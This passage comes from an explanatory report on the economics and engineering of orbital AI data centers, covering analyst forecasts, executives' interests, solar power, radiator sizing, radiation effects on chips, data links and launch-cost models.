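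SpaceX and Deutsche Bank agreed fairly closely on when testing would start, but differed on how quickly a successful test would lead to low costs. Musk also has a history of promising technology too early. In *SpaceX Initiation Report*, a study for the financial data company PitchBook, Granda (2026) expected investors to multiply the company's timelines by 1.5 to 2.5 while still believing in its direction. Applied to the Davos forecast, this turns two to three years into three to seven and a half, or a date between early 2029 and mid-2033. The later date is close to Deutsche Bank's view. But Granda's factor describes how investors treat Musk's promises, and a technology that has never worked at scale could take even longer.

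### Gartner's "peak insanity"

In the harshest of the published opinions, Ray wrote that the rush to develop data centers in space had reached "peak insanity" and that companies were wasting money on a bubble. The Register covered the analysis on February 25, judging by the link in a digest by Observatory Agent Phenomenology. Huang told investors on the same day that the economics of data centers in space were poor.

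Ray's first reason was the cost of launching hardware. Orbital data centers would also have to survive temperature swings from 100 to 400 kelvin, or about −173°C to 127°C, and Ray estimated that suitable components, such as solar panels, cost roughly 1,000 times as much as their equivalents on the ground, according to the summary site Briefly. Repairs would mean sending engineers into space instead of astronauts, which nobody can do at present. heise online, which had access to the analysis, reported two further objections in *Peak insanity*: cooling is difficult in a vacuum, and the links between Earth and orbit are too slow to send data up for processing and back.

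The thousandfold figure probably reflects components made in small numbers for spacecraft that must not fail. SpaceX had more than 9,600 working Starlink satellites in February, by Granda's count, and a company building at that scale should pay much less for each part, though still more than a ground operator does. An orbital data center also needs far larger solar panels than a communications satellite.

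Ray's objection about data links is stronger for some jobs than for others. A chatbot question and its answer each take up a few kilobytes, so a satellite could serve many users over a modest connection. Video, large collections of company documents and training data for new models are much bigger. The objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that orbital data centers could do all the work of ground ones, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could handle text-based inference, the work their supporters most often propose.

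Ray's argument about repairs is stronger. Yu and colleagues considered robotic spacecraft that could swap out broken parts, but thought a capable one would be too expensive to build. An operator could leave broken chips in place and launch replacements, as satellite companies do now. But AI chips are expensive, and each failure in orbit permanently reduces what the satellite can earn. On the ground, an operator can replace one faulty part and keep using the rest of the rack.

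Ray also feared that companies would build too little on Earth if the enthusiasm for space lasted too long. They could instead put data centers underwater, as Microsoft has tried, or in Iceland, the Arctic or the Saudi desert, where permits are easier to get.

Ray allowed one exception, saying the technology would end up supporting "only data produced in space for consumption in space". One of Ray's examples was removing cloud cover from satellite images before transmitting them. Those images are then sent to Earth, so the exception must cover data collected in space wherever people use it. Nvidia's March release emphasized much the same market, so Ray and Nvidia disagreed much less than the headlines suggested, at least until the Kyber Galaxy announcement in December.

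Ray advised anyone afraid of missing out to watch launch prices, because only a large fall could indicate that Ray's forecast was partly wrong. Even then, heise online reported, the other problems would remain. Ray added that governments might push such projects forward "regardless of viability", so the launch of a data center would not by itself prove Ray wrong about the economics.

### An option within SpaceX's value

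Unlike Gartner, investment analysts had to value SpaceX, which meant estimating what an unproven business might be worth today.

In a March 2 study, Granda estimated SpaceX's value at $1.4 trillion and assigned "zero revenue" to orbital data centers. Granda accepted that they addressed real shortages of power, cooling and permits on the ground, but calculated that SpaceX's full plan would take about 6,667 flights a year of Starship, its largest rocket, or about 18 a day. SpaceX attempted 170 orbital launches of all kinds in 2025. Granda therefore treated orbital data centers as a "long-duration" call option. A call option is the right to buy something later at a fixed price. It has some value even when success is unlikely, because the holder can gain a great deal if the price rises far enough and can otherwise let the option expire.

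PitchBook's parent company, the investment research firm Morningstar, published its own valuation of SpaceX in June, shortly before the shares began trading. Morningstar's *SpaceX IPO Deep Dive* (2026) weighted three scenarios for SpaceX's AI business by probability. It gave a 7% chance to the most optimistic, "Moonshot", in which orbital data centers supply 20% of the world's AI computing capacity by 2040 and SpaceX is worth $154 a share. The weighted estimate was $63 a share, less than half SpaceX's asking price of $135.

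The 7% is the chance that SpaceX takes a fifth of the market. Morningstar's middle scenario also assumes that SpaceX commercializes orbital data centers, but on a smaller scale, so the chance that they work at all is higher than 7%. Morningstar calculated that to justify a price of $135, an investor would have to put the chance of Moonshot at 77% and the chance of the middle scenario at 23%, with no chance of failure.

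The three AI scenarios together contributed $16.50 to the estimate, about a quarter of the total. Morningstar's *Why We Think the SpaceX IPO Is Overvalued* compared this sum to a call option on orbital AI. The increase from Granda's zero isn't evidence that Morningstar had become more hopeful, because Granda had left SpaceX's newly acquired AI company, xAI, out of the model. After SpaceX's second-quarter results, Morningstar kept its estimate at $62 and wrote that investors were still assuming too much about reusable rockets and orbital data centers.

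The weights are judgments. Nobody can calculate a 7% chance from past cases, because there are none, and no outcome by 2040 could disprove it. The 77% figure is more useful because it follows from arithmetic if a reader accepts Morningstar's value for each scenario. It is how confident investors would have to be to pay the asking price.

### Opinions after the announcement

Few of the prominent research firms responded to Nvidia directly. Analysts at the technology research firm Futurum Group called the ambitions for computing in space "aspirational", according to New Space Economy. The website took this to mean that the business depends on engineering breakthroughs that haven't happened, which is a broad inference from one word. Futurum's writing from before the announcement was more positive. Patience (2026), in *SpaceX Acquires xAI*, a Futurum note dated February 3, wrote that the merger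 could disrupt both cloud computing and satellite communications, and described a new era of "ambition – and risk."

Analysys Mason, a telecommunications consulting firm, has published a report on the market, *Orbital data centres: trends and analysis*, and several shorter pieces. In August, the firm predicted in *Orbital data centres are the new space cloud layer* that scarce capacity and high deployment costs would keep prices high. It expected early customers to be governments, armed forces and others with unusual needs, and operators to be mostly testing the technology and securing an early position. Orbital data centers would extend the cloud, while most computing stayed on the ground. In another Analysys Mason article, *Orbital data centres can complement terrestrial data centres*, Rousseau and Sherrington wrote that orbital data centers would not replace ground facilities "anytime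 soon" but had an important role to play. The firm charges $549 for that article, so it benefits modestly from interest in the market.

Opinion softened somewhat over the spring. In June, Axios reported that building data centers in space was more complicated than supporters might suggest, but that experts considered it "increasingly doable." That judgment was about engineering and left open whether the data centers would be profitable. When Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy in December, Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space* that its financial feasibility was "anybody's guess."

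### What the executives stood to gain

Musk had a direct interest in persuading investors that the technology was two or three years away. He runs SpaceX, which would launch and own the satellites and, through xAI, use their computing power. He was also preparing to sell shares in SpaceX while making these forecasts, and in January Reuters' sources expected part of the money to pay for developing AI satellites.

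Bezos's interests are more mixed. Blue Origin would gain from a large new market for rockets, and by June it had filed for permission to launch its own data centers. But Amazon earns much of its profit from renting out computers on the ground. It also petitioned against SpaceX, according to an IBM article on orbital data centers. The petition is weak evidence that Amazon thinks orbital data centers can't work, because Amazon competes with SpaceX in satellite internet and has reason to oppose its expansion either way.

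Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the idea of orbital data centers "ridiculous" in February. OpenAI competes with xAI and has committed to enormous amounts of computing on the ground, so it would suffer if a rival obtained cheaper power in orbit.

Altman's position on orbital data centers is less settled than his dismissal suggests. Deutsche Bank had listed OpenAI among the companies exploring them, and Analysys Mason's *Orbital versus terrestrial data centres* names Altman as a prominent advocate, alongside Musk, Bezos and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. This does not necessarily mean that Altman changed sides, because a company can study an idea for the 2030s while its chief executive dismisses it as a way to get computing power now.

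Musk's position had not visibly changed by December, when the plan was still for a million satellites. The research firms' views were also consistent, and Morningstar changed its estimate by only a dollar.

### Disagreements about different questions

Some of this disagreement arises because people mean different things when they say that orbital data centers "will work". They may mean that computers in orbit have uses that customers will pay for, that they will be cheaper than computers on the ground, or that this will happen soon. Evidence for one of these claims doesn't settle the others.

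| Source | Date of statement | Main use expected | Cheaper than on the ground? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bezos | Late 2025 | Gigawatt-scale data centers | Yes, within 10 to 20 years |
| Deutsche Bank | December 2025 to February 2026 | Small tests, then large constellations in the 2030s | Close to parity well into the 2030s |
| Musk | January 2026 | AI computing in general | Yes, within two to three years |
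| Gartner | February 2026 | Data collected in space | No |
| Morningstar | June 2026 | AI computing, on a scale that varies by scenario | Possibly, but unproven before 2028 |
| Analysys Mason | August 2026 | Government, defense and niche customers | No, at first |

Only the last two statements in the table were made after Nvidia's announcement. Everyone in the table, even Ray, accepts that computers in orbit have some use. Only Musk expects them to be the cheapest option before 2030. Bezos's and Deutsche Bank's views are closer to each other than to Musk's, although news coverage usually grouped Bezos with the enthusiasts and the bank with the doubters.

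Some customers may also accept a higher price. An army, for example, may pay several times the normal price to process images without sending them through a foreign ground station. The consulting firm BCG expected orbital data centers to remain more expensive than ground ones but still win a meaningful share of AI work, and Bain & Company thought they could begin to scale in the early 2030s. These forecasts give some support to Nvidia's hopes of selling chips for space, but not to the claim that orbit will solve AI's electricity problem, because that requires a price ordinary customers will pay.

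### The argument over launch costs

The critics' best point is that orbital data centers must beat ground data centers, which are also improving. Ground operators don't have to pay for rockets, can repair their machines, and also benefit from every advance in chips. For this reason, BNP Paribas analyst Nick Jones thought launch costs would have to fall from $1,500 or more per kilogram to about $300, SatNews reported the day before Nvidia's announcement.

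Supporters can reply that SpaceX has made cuts of this size before. Morningstar, though unenthusiastic, credits the company with reducing the cost of launching a kilogram by more than 95%. Granda estimated that a fully reusable Starship could cut SpaceX's internal launch costs by about another 80%. Applied to the roughly $1,500 per kilogram that Yu and colleagues estimated for SpaceX's current rocket, that cut would bring the cost to about $300, which is Jones's threshold. Jeff Thornburg, who led the development of Starship's engine at SpaceX, told Goldman (2026) of Fortune magazine that engineers already know how to build rockets, spacecraft and solar arrays. "Engineers will find ways to make this work," Thornburg said, adding that the question was how long it would take.

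The reply is much stronger for SpaceX than for most of its rivals, because SpaceX would pay its own cost for a launch, while a startup such as Starcloud would pay whatever price SpaceX charged. It also depends on Starship, which SpaceX has yet to perfect. The rocket's upper stage has to survive temperatures of about 1,800°F (980°C) during reentry and then fly again without lengthy repairs. Morningstar assumed that SpaceX would manage this eventually, possibly late, and that Starship could be operating at scale by 2029. Musk expects orbit to be the cheapest place for AI by January of that year at the latest.

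Expert opinion is more informative about this dependence than about dates. Ray told doubters to watch launch prices, and Morningstar based its best case on a reusable Starship. *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, a 2026 assessment by the research organization Forethought, found that the cost case rests almost entirely on reusing Starship. Although these analysts disagree about the outcome, they agree on what would change it, which gives investors something to check. Their agreement is weaker support for any particular price threshold because they draw on only a few published estimates. Yu and colleagues, for instance, took their figure of $200 per kilogram from Google's paper on its satellite project.

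Cheap launches would also ease some other objections, because operators could afford to send up spare chips, thicker radiation shielding and heavier radiators. Yu and colleagues considered the obstacles engineering problems, but still thought that cooling a large group of AI chips would take "some type of breakthrough" in radiators.

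## The case for solar power in orbit, and the problem of heat

Even with free launches, a satellite could run AI chips only if it collected enough power and got rid of the heat. Space is a good place to collect solar power because the Sun hardly ever sets there. The extreme cold helps much less with cooling than it might seem to, although supporters often describe both the sunlight and the cold as natural advantages.

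### Who made the electricity pitch

Nvidia's March release mentioned solar power only in a quotation from Aetherflux's founder, Baiju Bhatt, and reporters added the point about an electricity shortage themselves. The day after the release, Gülen (2026) described the announcement in the context of strained power grids, rising electricity costs and competition to use solar energy in space. Shein wrote that AI was moving into orbit as "Earth's energy resources are being taxed."

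Some outlets also credited Nvidia with its partners' words. Bisnow's *Nvidia Launches Line Of Processors For AI Data Centers In Space* acknowledged that Huang had mostly talked about satellite data, but then said Nvidia had "made clear" that it expected AI work to move off the Earth. It quoted the company as saying that its module "unlocks scalable, space-based AI infrastructure beyond Earth," but those words are Bhatt's. Nvidia published them, so it presumably didn't object, but Bhatt was describing the plans of a company that wants to sell power and computing in space. Huang's keynote would have been better evidence. SAE Media Group's *NVIDIA's Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit* quoted him as saying, "In the future, we'll also build data centers in space", though without giving electricity as the reason.

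Wccftech's *NVIDIA Silently Builds an Orbital AI Empire With 5 Partners* reported that Nvidia projected energy costs ten times lower in orbit than on Earth. The projection actually came from Starcloud, a startup whose business depends on it.

Musk made the case for solar power in orbit on SpaceX's website in February, Bisnow reported: "It's always sunny in space!" *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Google's Project Suncatcher, traces the idea of solar power from space to a 1941 short story by Isaac Asimov. The difficulty was getting the electricity down to the ground. An orbital data center avoids this by using the power where the panels collect it and sending down only the results of the computing.

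Nvidia adopted the argument later. An earlier version of its *Space Computing* product page described orbital data centers as satellites that process AI workloads in space instead of sending raw data to Earth. It did not mention solar power. Nvidia was still using that version in May or later, since the page called Aetherflux by its new name, Cowboy Space. By December, Nvidia was advertising "abundant solar power, radiative cooling, and room to scale." On its technical blog, Nvidia (2026) added that token consumption had grown more than 35-fold during the year and that meeting demand would require more computing capacity.

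The December product page also lists the spacecraft, solar arrays, cooling, communications and launch as the responsibility of Nvidia's partners. Nvidia benefits from the case for solar power in orbit, but SpaceX and others have to build the systems on which that case depends.

### How much more sunlight there is in orbit

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square meter facing the Sun. On the ground, manufacturers rate panels at 1,000 watts per square meter, which is roughly full sun at midday. Night, clouds and low sun reduce the average far below that. A panel's capacity factor is its average output as a share of its rated output, and 25% is a good figure for a solar farm. For a panel in constant sunlight, the advantage is then:

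1,361 ÷ (1,000 × 0.25) = 5.4

Google's figure is higher. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues wrote that a panel in the right orbit receives up to eight times as much solar energy per year as one at mid-latitude on Earth. By the same arithmetic, this implies a capacity factor of about 17% on the ground, which is plausible for a fixed panel under fairly cloudy skies. But a company choosing between orbit and a solar farm would compare orbit with a desert site, where panels that track the Sun might have a capacity factor of 30%. Orbit might then provide only 4.5 times as much energy.

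Only some orbits get constant sunlight. In *Orbital Data Centers*, Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculated that a satellite 550 km up can spend 36 minutes of each 95-minute orbit in the Earth's shadow. Based on mid-range values from Turyshev's tables, it would need about 650 kg of batteries to keep 100 kilowatts of equipment running during that time. Its solar panels would also have to be about 66% larger than in constant sunlight, to recharge the batteries while running the computers.

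Designers therefore favor a dawn-dusk sun-synchronous orbit. The pull of the Earth's equatorial bulge slowly turns a satellite's orbit. At the right altitude and tilt, the orbit turns exactly once a year and so keeps the same angle to the Sun. A dawn-dusk satellite stays above the boundary between day and night, with the Sun always to one side. Turyshev treats its time in shadow as roughly zero, although such satellites have short eclipses around one of the solstices. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that terawatts (thousands of gigawatts) of computing could fit into these orbits.

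Solar panels in orbit therefore need only an eighth to a quarter of the area of panels on the ground to produce the same power. Their cost does not fall by the same factor, because they have to be launched.

The number of satellites needed is also daunting. By Turyshev's count, one gigawatt would take 10,000 satellites of 100 kilowatts each, not counting spares. Matching the projected growth in American data-center demand between 2023 and 2028 would take 170,000 to 461,000 satellites.

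### Why a vacuum does not cool chips

A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat. On Earth, fans or pumps move that heat into air or water, which carries it away. A satellite is surrounded by vacuum, which insulates it just as the vacuum in a flask keeps coffee hot. Although space is cold, heat can leave a satellite only as infrared radiation from its surfaces.

GeekRadar's *NVIDIA's Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) explains that a liquid loop can take heat from a satellite's processors much as it does on the ground, but must carry it to radiators, large panels that release the heat into space. If the radiators are too small, the computer has to slow down even when it has plenty of electricity.

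The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the amount a surface radiates:

heat radiated (watts) = emissivity × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × area × temperature⁴

The area is in square meters and the temperature is in kelvin, a scale that starts at absolute zero. Emissivity runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a surface radiates compared with a perfect radiator. Because radiated heat rises with the fourth power of temperature, a radiator that is 10% hotter can be about a third smaller and emit the same amount of heat. But engineers can't simply run the radiator hot, because heat flows to it from the chips only if the chips are hotter, and chips become less efficient and wear out sooner as they get hotter.

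### Panels and radiators for a 100-kilowatt satellite

Suppose a satellite uses 100 kilowatts and its solar cells turn 30% of sunlight into electricity. Each square meter produces 408 watts, so the satellite needs about 245 m² of panels, slightly less than a tennis court.

If the radiator runs at 320 K (47°C) and has an emissivity of 0.9, each square meter of its surface radiates 535 watts. A flat panel radiates from both faces, which gives 1,070 watts per square meter of panel, so the satellite would need about 93 m² of panel. It would need 121 m² at 300 K and 65 m² at 350 K.

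Those areas would be enough only if no heat came in from outside, but sunlight, sunlight reflected by the Earth and the Earth's own infrared all warm the radiator. Turyshev calculated that a radiator that absorbs 20% of what it emits must be 25% larger, and one that absorbs 40% must be 67% larger, which would raise 93 m² to 117 or 156 m². Direct sunlight is the worst case, because even a white surface that absorbs only a fifth of it would take in 272 watts per square meter when facing the Sun, half of what that face emits. The satellite must therefore keep its radiators edge-on to the Sun while its solar panels face it.

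A real design also loses power in wiring and conversion, uses some for pumps and steering, and must still work when its panels are old. With these allowances, Turyshev's base case for one megawatt of computing has 5,640 m² of solar panels and 2,500 m² of radiating surface, which 1,250 m² of radiator panel can provide if both faces radiate.

The same calculation applies to the adapted NVL72 that Nvidia announced for the first Starmind satellite. The power levels below are illustrative and do not come from Nvidia. A 72-GPU system would draw 200 kilowatts if each GPU and its share of the other hardware used about 2.8 kilowatts.

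| Computing power | Solar panels, ideal | Radiator, ideal | Solar panels, Turyshev's allowances | Radiator, Turyshev's allowances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 kW | 245 m² | 93 m² | 564 m² | 125 m² |
| 150 kW | 367 m² | 140 m² | 846 m² | 188 m² |
| 200 kW | 490 m² | 187 m² | 1,128 m² | 250 m² |
| 250 kW | 612 m² | 234 m² | 1,410 m² | 313 m² |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimate that a Starlink v2 mini satellite has about 105 m² of solar panels and produces 28 kilowatts. A 200-kilowatt orbital rack would need five to eleven times as much panel area. A spacecraft that size would be large but physically possible.

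One widely reported design would not work as the press described it, because the solar array is too small. According to SlashGear's *Nvidia Is Shooting One Of Its Most Powerful Chips Into Space*, Starcloud thought about four square kilometers of panels could power a 5-gigawatt data center. Wccftech repeated that area. Each square meter would have to produce 1,250 watts, or 92% of the sunlight reaching it, which is far beyond any solar cell. The array was probably meant to be four kilometers on each side, or 16 square kilometers, which would require an ordinary efficiency of 23%.

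### Does orbit avoid resource-intensive cooling?

As The Motley Fool summarized the idea, data centers in orbit need no resource-intensive cooling. Starcloud's narrower claim is that radiating heat into space removes the need for water-intensive cooling systems and for chillers, the large refrigeration machines that many data centers use, according to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*.

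Starcloud is right about water and chillers, but newer computers on the ground can also run without chillers. Nvidia says the ground version of the NVL72 accepts cooling liquid at 45°C, which is hot enough for outside air to cool it again without refrigeration. According to the company, this and a closed liquid loop save millions of gallons of water per megawatt each year. An orbital data center therefore saves much less compared with a new data center of this kind than with an older one that uses evaporative cooling.

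(The same figure suggests that 320 K is a sensible radiator temperature. Liquid at 45°C is at 318 K, and a radiator cooling it to that point would be slightly warmer on average.)

Mass is the scarce resource in orbit. Turyshev estimates that radiators weigh 2 to 10 kg per square meter, including pipes, supports and puncture protection, so the radiators for one megawatt would weigh 5 to 25 tonnes. Small meteoroids and debris are a constant threat, and larger radiators are more likely to be hit. A leak in a single large cooling loop could disable the whole satellite, so designers have to divide the radiator into sections with separate valves, which adds weight.

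In Turyshev's base case, solar panels, batteries and radiators together weigh 29.4 kg per kilowatt of computing, and the rest of the spacecraft brings the total to between 34 and 59 kg. A 100-kilowatt satellite would therefore weigh 3.4 to 5.9 tonnes. Every kilogram costs money to launch, so cooling in orbit is resource-intensive even though it uses no water. Wccftech's statement that power and cooling in space are "unlimited" is wrong, because a satellite has only as much of either as its panels and radiators provide.

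### Radiation and aging panels

Fast particles from the Sun and from deep space damage electronics slowly and also cause sudden errors. Engineers measure the accumulated dose in rads.

Google has tested one of its AI chips, the Trillium TPU, for both effects. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put the chip and its host server in a proton beam at the University of California, Davis. They expected a well-shielded chip in a dawn-dusk orbit to receive about 150 rads a year, or 750 over a five-year mission. In stress tests, the chip's high-bandwidth memory began to behave irregularly at 2,000 rads, nearly three times the expected five-year dose. The researchers saw no permanent failure from the accumulated dose, even at 15,000 rads.

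Their result depends on heavy shielding, equivalent to 10 mm of aluminum, which weighs 27 kg per square meter. Turyshev assumes only a few millimeters and estimates a dose of about 5,000 rads over five years in a similar orbit. That is higher than the dose at which memory began to behave irregularly in Google's tests, so an operator who saves weight on shielding accepts a greater risk to the memory.

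Sudden errors are harder to avoid. The most troublesome are silent ones, in which a particle changes a result and nothing reports a fault. The Google team recorded about one silent error for every 17 rads of radiation, or roughly nine per chip per year at the dose they expected. For a chip producing one answer a second, they calculated about one failure in 3 million answers, which they judged probably acceptable for inference.

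Errors are a bigger problem in training, because many chips work on one calculation for weeks and an undetected error can spread through the model. The memory also had an uncorrectable error about every 44 rads, which stopped the test. At the expected dose, a satellite with 72 such chips would have one every day and a half. A training run on 10,000 chips would have about four an hour, and each might force the run to restart from its last saved copy. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues said the effect on training needed further study.

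These rates are for Google's chip, and Nvidia's could do better or worse. Huang said that Thor is "radiation approved," but that doesn't establish that Rubin is, because Rubin is a different and much larger processor.

Radiation and repeated heating and cooling also wear out solar cells. Turyshev expects panels to retain 75% to 95% of their original output at the end of a mission. To finish with the equivalent of 245 m², a satellite would have to start with 258 to 327 m². An operator could instead launch fewer panels and run fewer chips in later years. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) argues that software for orbital data centers needs to allow for such changes, since a satellite's computing capacity varies with its power, temperature and radiation exposure.

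### What the data links allow

Ray, the Gartner analyst, objected that links between Earth and orbit were too slow. The best demonstrated speed is a respectable 200 gigabits per second, which NASA's TBIRD mission reached in 2023 when it sent data by laser from low orbit to the ground, according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues.

No satellite can keep that up all day, because it is often out of sight of a ground station and lasers don't pass through thick cloud. Turyshev's example assumes that a satellite can see a station 20% of the time, that at least one of four stations has clear sky 94% of the time, and that 30% of the capacity goes to overheads:

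200 × 0.20 × 0.94 × 0.70 = about 26 gigabits per second on average

Whether that is enough depends on how much data each job moves per kilowatt-hour of computing. Turyshev's ceiling is 14.8 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour for a one-megawatt satellite that is busy 80% of the time. With the same link, the ceiling is 148 gigabytes for a 100-kilowatt satellite and 1.5 gigabytes for a 10-megawatt one. Larger satellites therefore need more laser terminals to move as much data per kilowatt-hour.

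A text conversation is far below this limit. If a question and answer take 10 kilobytes and one watt-hour, a kilowatt-hour of computing moves 10 megabytes, about 1,500 times less than the ceiling for the one-megawatt satellite. Even if the answer took a tenth as much energy, the link would have ample room. The harder problem for a chatbot is staying connected, since users won't wait for a satellite to come into view of a ground station. *Space AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes addressing this with one group of satellites that would fly over users and relay their requests, and clusters in dawn-dusk orbits that would do the heavy computing.

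Ray's objection is also weaker than it looks when applied to training data. At 26 gigabits per second, a petabyte would take about three and a half days to upload, assuming the link is as fast going up as coming down. An operator could load the data once and then train on it for weeks.

For training, the links between satellites are the harder ones. Chips that train a model together exchange data constantly, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues estimated that each connection between satellites would need about 10 terabits per second. Commercial laser links between satellites carry between 1 and 100 gigabits per second. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so the team proposed flying the satellites close together. Their example has 81 satellites within a kilometer of the cluster's center, with some neighbors only 100 to 200 meters apart. In a laboratory test, they reached 800 gigabits per second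 in each direction, an encouraging result but less than a tenth of the target.

Others would put more of the computing on one structure. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of computers and solar panels joined by tethers, with 2 to 20 megawatts for inference. This design would need fewer fast links through open space, but at that size the connection to the ground becomes a tighter constraint unless the operator adds terminals.

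Turyshev's limits and Google's tests together sort the proposed jobs fairly clearly:

| Work | Data passing between Earth and orbit | Hardest technical limit |
|---|---|---|
| Analyzing images on the satellite that took them | Less than without a computer on board | Size and power of the satellite |
| Answering text questions | A few kilobytes each | Constant contact with users |
| Training on data loaded in advance | Large at first, then small | Links between satellites; radiation errors |
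| Processing video or company archives from Earth | Large all the time | Links to the ground |

Turyshev considers two early uses credible. One is analyzing satellite images, and the other is adding computers to a communications network already in orbit, where customers already pay for the satellites and ground stations. Kepler, the Nvidia partner with Jetson Orin modules on its relay satellites, is an example of the second. Turyshev found that orbit can compete for general computing sold to users on Earth only if the work moves little data, the satellites stay busy and last for years, and building and launching them becomes very cheap.

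## Cost estimates for orbital and ground data centers

Most published estimates of the launch price at which orbital data centers could compete fall between $50 and $300 per kilogram, while most estimates of today's price are $1,500 or more. The estimates use different assumptions about rockets and satellites, and they also include different costs.

### How a cost model works

A model compares the cost of one kilowatt of working computers in orbit with the cost of the same kilowatt on the ground. In orbit, much of the cost depends on mass:

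cost per kilowatt = mass per kilowatt × (launch price + building cost per kilogram) + chips + communications and operations

Mass per kilowatt is the mass of the whole satellite divided by the computing power it supports. At 20 kg per kilowatt, satellites supporting 1 gigawatt of computing weigh 20,000 tonnes. On the ground, the operator pays for a building, electrical equipment, cooling and chips, and then for electricity and staff every year.

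Orbital and ground data centers both need chips, so some cost estimates leave them out, which raises the ratio of orbital to ground costs. Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap* puts the cost before chips at $75 per watt in orbit and $17 on the ground, a ratio of about 4.5. Forethought allows $25.6 billion for the computing hardware in 1 GW, or $25.60 per watt. Adding that to both figures lowers the ratio to 2.4, but the gap is still $58 per watt.

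Futurum also noted that Nvidia's next large systems may cost $100 per watt, and suggested that this brings the cost of ground data centers closer to that of orbital ones. But an orbital operator would have to buy the same hardware, so more expensive chips would reduce the extra cost of orbit as a percentage of the total, but not in dollars.

Financing matters because satellites wear out sooner than buildings. Analysts spread a purchase over its lifetime with the capital recovery factor, which is the share of the price that the owner must earn back each year:

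r(1 + r)ⁿ ÷ ((1 + r)ⁿ − 1)

Here r is the interest rate and n is the lifetime in years. At 10% interest, the factor is 11.7% for a building that lasts 20 years and 26.4% for a satellite that lasts five. A dollar spent on the satellite therefore costs more than twice as much per year.

The cost of computing is the yearly cost divided by the work done. Chips busy half the time cost 60% more per useful hour than chips busy 80% of the time. By Turyshev's formula, losing about 10% of satellites a year over a five-year mission raises the cost of the computing delivered by 27%, and losing 20% a year raises it by 58%.

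Chips also fall behind newer models. If chips on the ground improve by 20% a year, Turyshev's 27% penalty rises to 93%. Ground operators often replace working chips because newer ones earn more from the same power supply, but an orbital operator can't install new chips in an old satellite. *Data Centers in Space*, by the consulting firm Altman Solon (2026), counts it as an advantage that orbital chips run until they break and avoid early replacement, but losing the option to upgrade saves the operator nothing.

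### BNP Paribas's estimate for 1 gigawatt

Nick Jones of BNP Paribas also estimated the cost of a 1 GW orbital data center in the note where he set the $300 launch threshold, according to SatNews. Launch would cost about $30–75 billion, and building the satellites, including their computers and solar panels, another $50 billion. A ground data center of the same size costs about $50 billion in total, or $35 billion by some estimates.

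Jones used launch prices of $1,500 to $3,600 per kilogram, so the mass follows by division:

$30 billion ÷ $1,500 per kg = 20 million kg

$75 billion ÷ $3,600 per kg = 20.8 million kg

One gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so the satellites would weigh 20 to 21 kg per kilowatt.

At Jones's threshold and 20 kg per kilowatt, launch would cost $6 billion and bring the total to $56 billion, still more than the ground data center. The satellites alone cost as much as the whole ground facility, so even free launches would only make the purchase prices equal. To cost less than ground data centers, orbital ones would also need cheaper satellites or lower running costs. Jones expected orbital and ground data centers to come closer to parity in the long term if cooling, solar power and links to the ground kept improving.

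The bank's headline estimate for 1 GW in orbit is "more than $100 billion" at current launch prices, but its own figures add up to between $80 billion and $125 billion. The total exceeds $100 billion only if launch costs more than about $2,500 per kilogram.

Purchase prices also understate the gap because satellites wear out sooner than ground facilities. If computing hardware costs $25.6 billion on both sides, as Forethought assumes, that leaves $24.4 billion for the ground building and its equipment, and the same for the rest of the satellites. At 10% interest, the building and its equipment cost $2.9 billion a year over 20 years. The rest of the satellites and a $6 billion launch cost $8.0 billion a year over five years. Even at Jones's threshold, an orbital operator would have to save about $5 billion a year on electricity and other running costs to match the cost of a ground data center.

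### Musk's 100 kilowatts per ton

Musk's calculation assumes much lighter satellites. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal* reported that launching a million tons of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton, would add 100 GW annually. The multiplication is right, but launching that much mass at 200 tons per Starship flight would take 5,000 flights a year, or about 14 a day.

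Musk's ratio works out to 10 kg per kilowatt, half the mass that BNP Paribas's figures imply. SpaceX's *STARMIND* product page lists 70 kilowatts per ton for the first satellite design, or 14.3 kg per kilowatt. The table shows what 1 GW would cost to launch at each mass, including 40 kg per kilowatt, Turyshev's representative value.

| Mass per kilowatt | Launch at $3,600/kg | At $1,500/kg | At $300/kg | At $100/kg |
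|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg (Musk) | $36 billion | $15 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion |
| 14.3 kg (SpaceX's page) | $51 billion | $21 billion | $4.3 billion | $1.4 billion |
| 20 kg (implied by BNP Paribas) | $72 billion | $30 billion | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| 40 kg (Turyshev) | $144 billion | $60 billion | $12 billion | $4 billion |

At today's launch prices, Musk's lighter satellite saves at least $15 billion compared with the bank's, but launch still adds $15–36 billion to the cost of the satellites. At $100 per kilogram, the difference between 10 and 20 kg has little effect on launch costs.

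SpaceX's figure may also slightly overstate the satellite's power per ton. The company lists the computing payload at 150 kilowatts peak and 120 kilowatts average. If the 70 kilowatts per ton refers to peak power, the satellite weighs about 18 kg per kilowatt of average power, close to BNP Paribas's implied mass.

Reaching 10 kg per kilowatt would require much lighter solar panels. Forethought calculated from SpaceX's specifications that the panels on its Starlink V3 satellites produce 91 watts per kilogram when new. At that rate, one kilowatt takes 11 kg of panels, which is more than Musk allows for the entire satellite. Forethought estimated that a stripped-down design might reach 189 watts per kilogram, or 5.3 kg per kilowatt, which would leave less than 5 kg for the radiators, computers and everything else.

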